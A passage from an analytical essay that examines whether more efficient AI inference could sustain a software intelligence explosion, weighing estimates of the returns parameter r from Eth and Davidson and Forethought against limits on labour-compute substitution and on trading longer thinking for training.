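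The calculation also assumes that labour and compute can substitute for each other smoothly. If research needs both in nearly fixed proportions, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and r can't stay above 1 for long, however efficient inference becomes.

### Faster researchers or smarter ones

Extra copies of a model don't help with tasks that it can't do however long it thinks. Epoch AI has remarked that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

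Eth and Davidson, and Forethought, have a partial answer, because their r describes what happens after AI can do every task in AI research. Even a system that first manages this by thinking for a long time would benefit from more efficient inference. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, so that ten million running systems do the work of a few thousand people. A tenfold efficiency gain would then multiply the workforce by ten. But the tasks can get harder as research advances, and greater efficiency may not help with a problem that none of the existing systems can solve.

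For this reason, some critics expect an explosion in speed sooner than one in intelligence. They think software that makes AI cheaper and faster could plausibly improve itself at an accelerating rate. But in their view, greater ability depends heavily on how much a system learns from each example, and so on how quickly it develops good judgement about which experiments to run. Running the same system faster doesn't directly change that. Forethought's efficiency-only estimate, an r of 1 to 2, is consistent with their claim about cost and speed.

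Longer thinking is one way for a speed explosion to become an intelligence explosion, because it uses inference savings to produce better answers. Forethought assumes that software could improve by 6 to 16 OOMs after full automation before reaching its limits. If inference can replace training over only about 3 OOMs, as the theoretical analysis cited in the reviewer's comments suggests, longer thinking would stop substituting for training early in such an explosion. Later savings would still allow more copies, or faster ones if the hardware permits, but each doubling of efficiency would add 1 doubling of copies to the numerator of r instead of 1.7. An r that includes the full factor of 1.85 may therefore be accurate for the first few OOMs but too high for the rest.
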